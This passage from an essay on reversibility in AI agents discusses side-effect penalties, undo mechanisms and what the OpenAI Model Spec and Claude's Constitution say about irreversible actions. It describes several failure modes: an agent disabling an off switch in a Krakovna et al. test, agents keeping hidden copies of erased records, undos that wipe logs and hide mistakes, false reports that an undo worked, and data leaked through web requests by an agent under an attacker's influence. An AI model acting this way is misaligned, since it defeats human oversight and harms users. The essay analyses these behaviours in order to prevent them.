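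A finer description would fix this, but it makes relative reachability much harder to compute, because the exact measure needs the reachability of every state from every other. Twenty settings with two possible values each give about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact version isn't practical beyond small grid worlds and suggest using a representative set of states instead. A representative set will leave out most small differences between files, the ones that separate a good reconstruction from the original. Hashes can catch these differences with less computation, because checking whether a file matches its original doesn't require mapping every state it could have been in.

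### Harm before the undo

A reversible action can still be dangerous. If an agent turns off a hospital alarm and turns it back on ten minutes later, the setting is restored, but a patient may have died in between. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't offer their classes as a replacement for judging how severe an action is or whether the agent has permission for it. Kang and colleagues likewise note that their score measures recoverability, not overall safety.

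An action can do harm even if it leaves nothing to undo. A web request looks like a read, but an agent under an attacker's influence can put private data into the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi studied 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A rule that paused the agent only before writes would have stopped 18 of them. Their own rule stopped all 29 because, once the agent had read any data, the rule treated every later web request to an unapproved address as irreversible. When they counted web requests as ordinary reads, their rule stopped only 18.

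Recoverability limits how long harm lasts. If an agent enters a wrong price that loses a shop $20 a minute, undoing the error after ten minutes limits the loss to $200. If the agent falsely reports that it has undone the error and nobody notices for a week, the loss grows to about $200,000. Recoverability helps when harm builds up gradually, but for the hospital alarm, people need a rule that stops the agent from acting in the first place.

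### Resistance to changes people want

An agent that values earlier states may also get in people's way, as the agent in the sushi restaurant did. For example, if a company has to erase a former customer's records, an agent that loses points for irreversible changes has a reason to keep a hidden copy.

An agent penalized for losing options might resist being switched off. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, an agent penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, presumably because staying on gave it more options. An agent penalized for any change in its options, including gains, left the switch alone. But penalizing every change can also discourage changes that people would welcome.

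The stepwise baseline answers part of this objection, since the agent is no longer penalized for what other people do. It doesn't help with the customer's records, because the agent itself erases them. For such cases, Krakovna and colleagues would rely on the task reward being large enough to outweigh the penalty, as it must be for an agent to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Somebody then has to set $\beta$ so that the agent will erase records when asked but won't break vases to save time.

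A better reply, because it doesn't depend on tuning, is that the agent needn't value recoverable states at all. If the harness saves every prior state, people can decide when to restore or delete one, and the agent only has to leave the snapshots alone. This fits the view of Soares and colleagues that it's better to build a system with no incentive to resist than to restrain one that has such an incentive.

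### Undoing the evidence

A thorough undo can remove the evidence that anything went wrong. Suppose an agent sends customer data to the wrong folder, notices, and restores the whole project, including its log files, to its state an hour earlier. Every file matches its earlier version, so the undo counts as a restoration. But nobody can find out that the data was exposed for an hour, or that the agent makes this kind of mistake.

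The log should therefore stay outside the state boundary, and an undo should add an entry to it without removing any, as Gray's bookkeepers did when they corrected an error. The harness's record of the undo, which it could also attach to the agent's report, would serve as the entry.

Like a snapshot, a log that stores the full text of each change will still contain a password after an undo removes it from the file. But the log can omit the contents and still record which file changed and when.

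### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Its section on controlling and communicating side effects, which neither developers nor users can override, directs models to minimize side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to prefer approaches that are easy to reverse. A model that plans an irreversible step should prepare for its plan to fail or for someone to shut it down partway through. OpenAI suggests backing up the state, doing a trial run, and documenting what the model did and how to reverse it.

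In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help cleaning up an email account. The model offers to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them, and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

Several of these rules resemble the conditions for corrigibility. The model must not make self-preservation or avoiding shutdown a goal of its own, and any subagents it starts must also obey requests to stop. The advice to document how to reverse an action also matters because a person may have to finish the undo after the agent has stopped.

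OpenAI also prefers actions that the model can easily reverse itself over ones that would need extra work from the user, but this leaves the undo to the agent that made the mistake. The section on side effects doesn't distinguish between copying back a saved file and writing a new one. Another rule partly addresses this by requiring the model to be explicit when it can't fulfill an instruction. "Undo that" is an instruction, so an agent that can only rewrite the file should say so.

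OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update to the Model Spec that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes list no change to the rules on side effects. OpenAI presents the Model Spec as a description of intended behavior, and acknowledged in the October 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully follow it.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) states that humanity doesn't need to get everything right in the transition to powerful AI, but that "we do need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes". The passage is about civilization, but similar reasoning applies to files, because people can learn from a mistake and try again only if they can recover from it.

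An honest agent will still wrongly report that it has restored a file if it doesn't know that its snapshot is older than the user's last edits. Under the constitution, Claude should be honest, which would cover reporting a failed undo. But Anthropic traces most foreseeable unsafe behavior to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of wisdom, and honesty addresses only some of these causes.
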